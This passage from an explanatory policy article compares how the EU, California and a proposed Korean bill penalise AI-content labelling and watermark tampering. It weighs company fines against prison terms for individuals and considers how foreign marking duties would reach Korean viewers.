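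The EU and California aim their penalties almost entirely at companies. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the EU maximum would be €30 million, more than a thousand times Korea's limit of 30 million won. California's daily penalty would pass the Korean limit on the fifth day. Neither law would penalise the man who made the fire clip for fun or the woman who cropped it. The EU's Article 50 exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and California's duties fall on generators, platforms and, from 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices. A private person can therefore set out to deceive without breaking the labelling rules in either place, but could still break laws on fraud or defamation.

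Kim's bill would reverse this balance, with prison for individuals and no reported increase in what companies pay. None of the three foreign laws sets its own prison term for tampering with an AI mark, so Kim and the other sponsors can't cite a foreign precedent for the prison terms, the part of the bill that needs the most justification. The lack of precedent doesn't make the Korean proposal wrong, since the EU and Californian rules are too new to show that company duties work better.

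The foreign rules may still affect Korea more than the bill would. OpenAI and Google must mark what they generate for Europeans and Californians, and a separate unmarked version for Koreans would make little sense. If they mark everything, Korean viewers will see more marked files whether or not the Assembly passes the watermark clause, and a ban on tampering would protect more files. The clause would then matter mainly for Korean companies that sell their generators only at home, and for small foreign companies that ignore the law everywhere.
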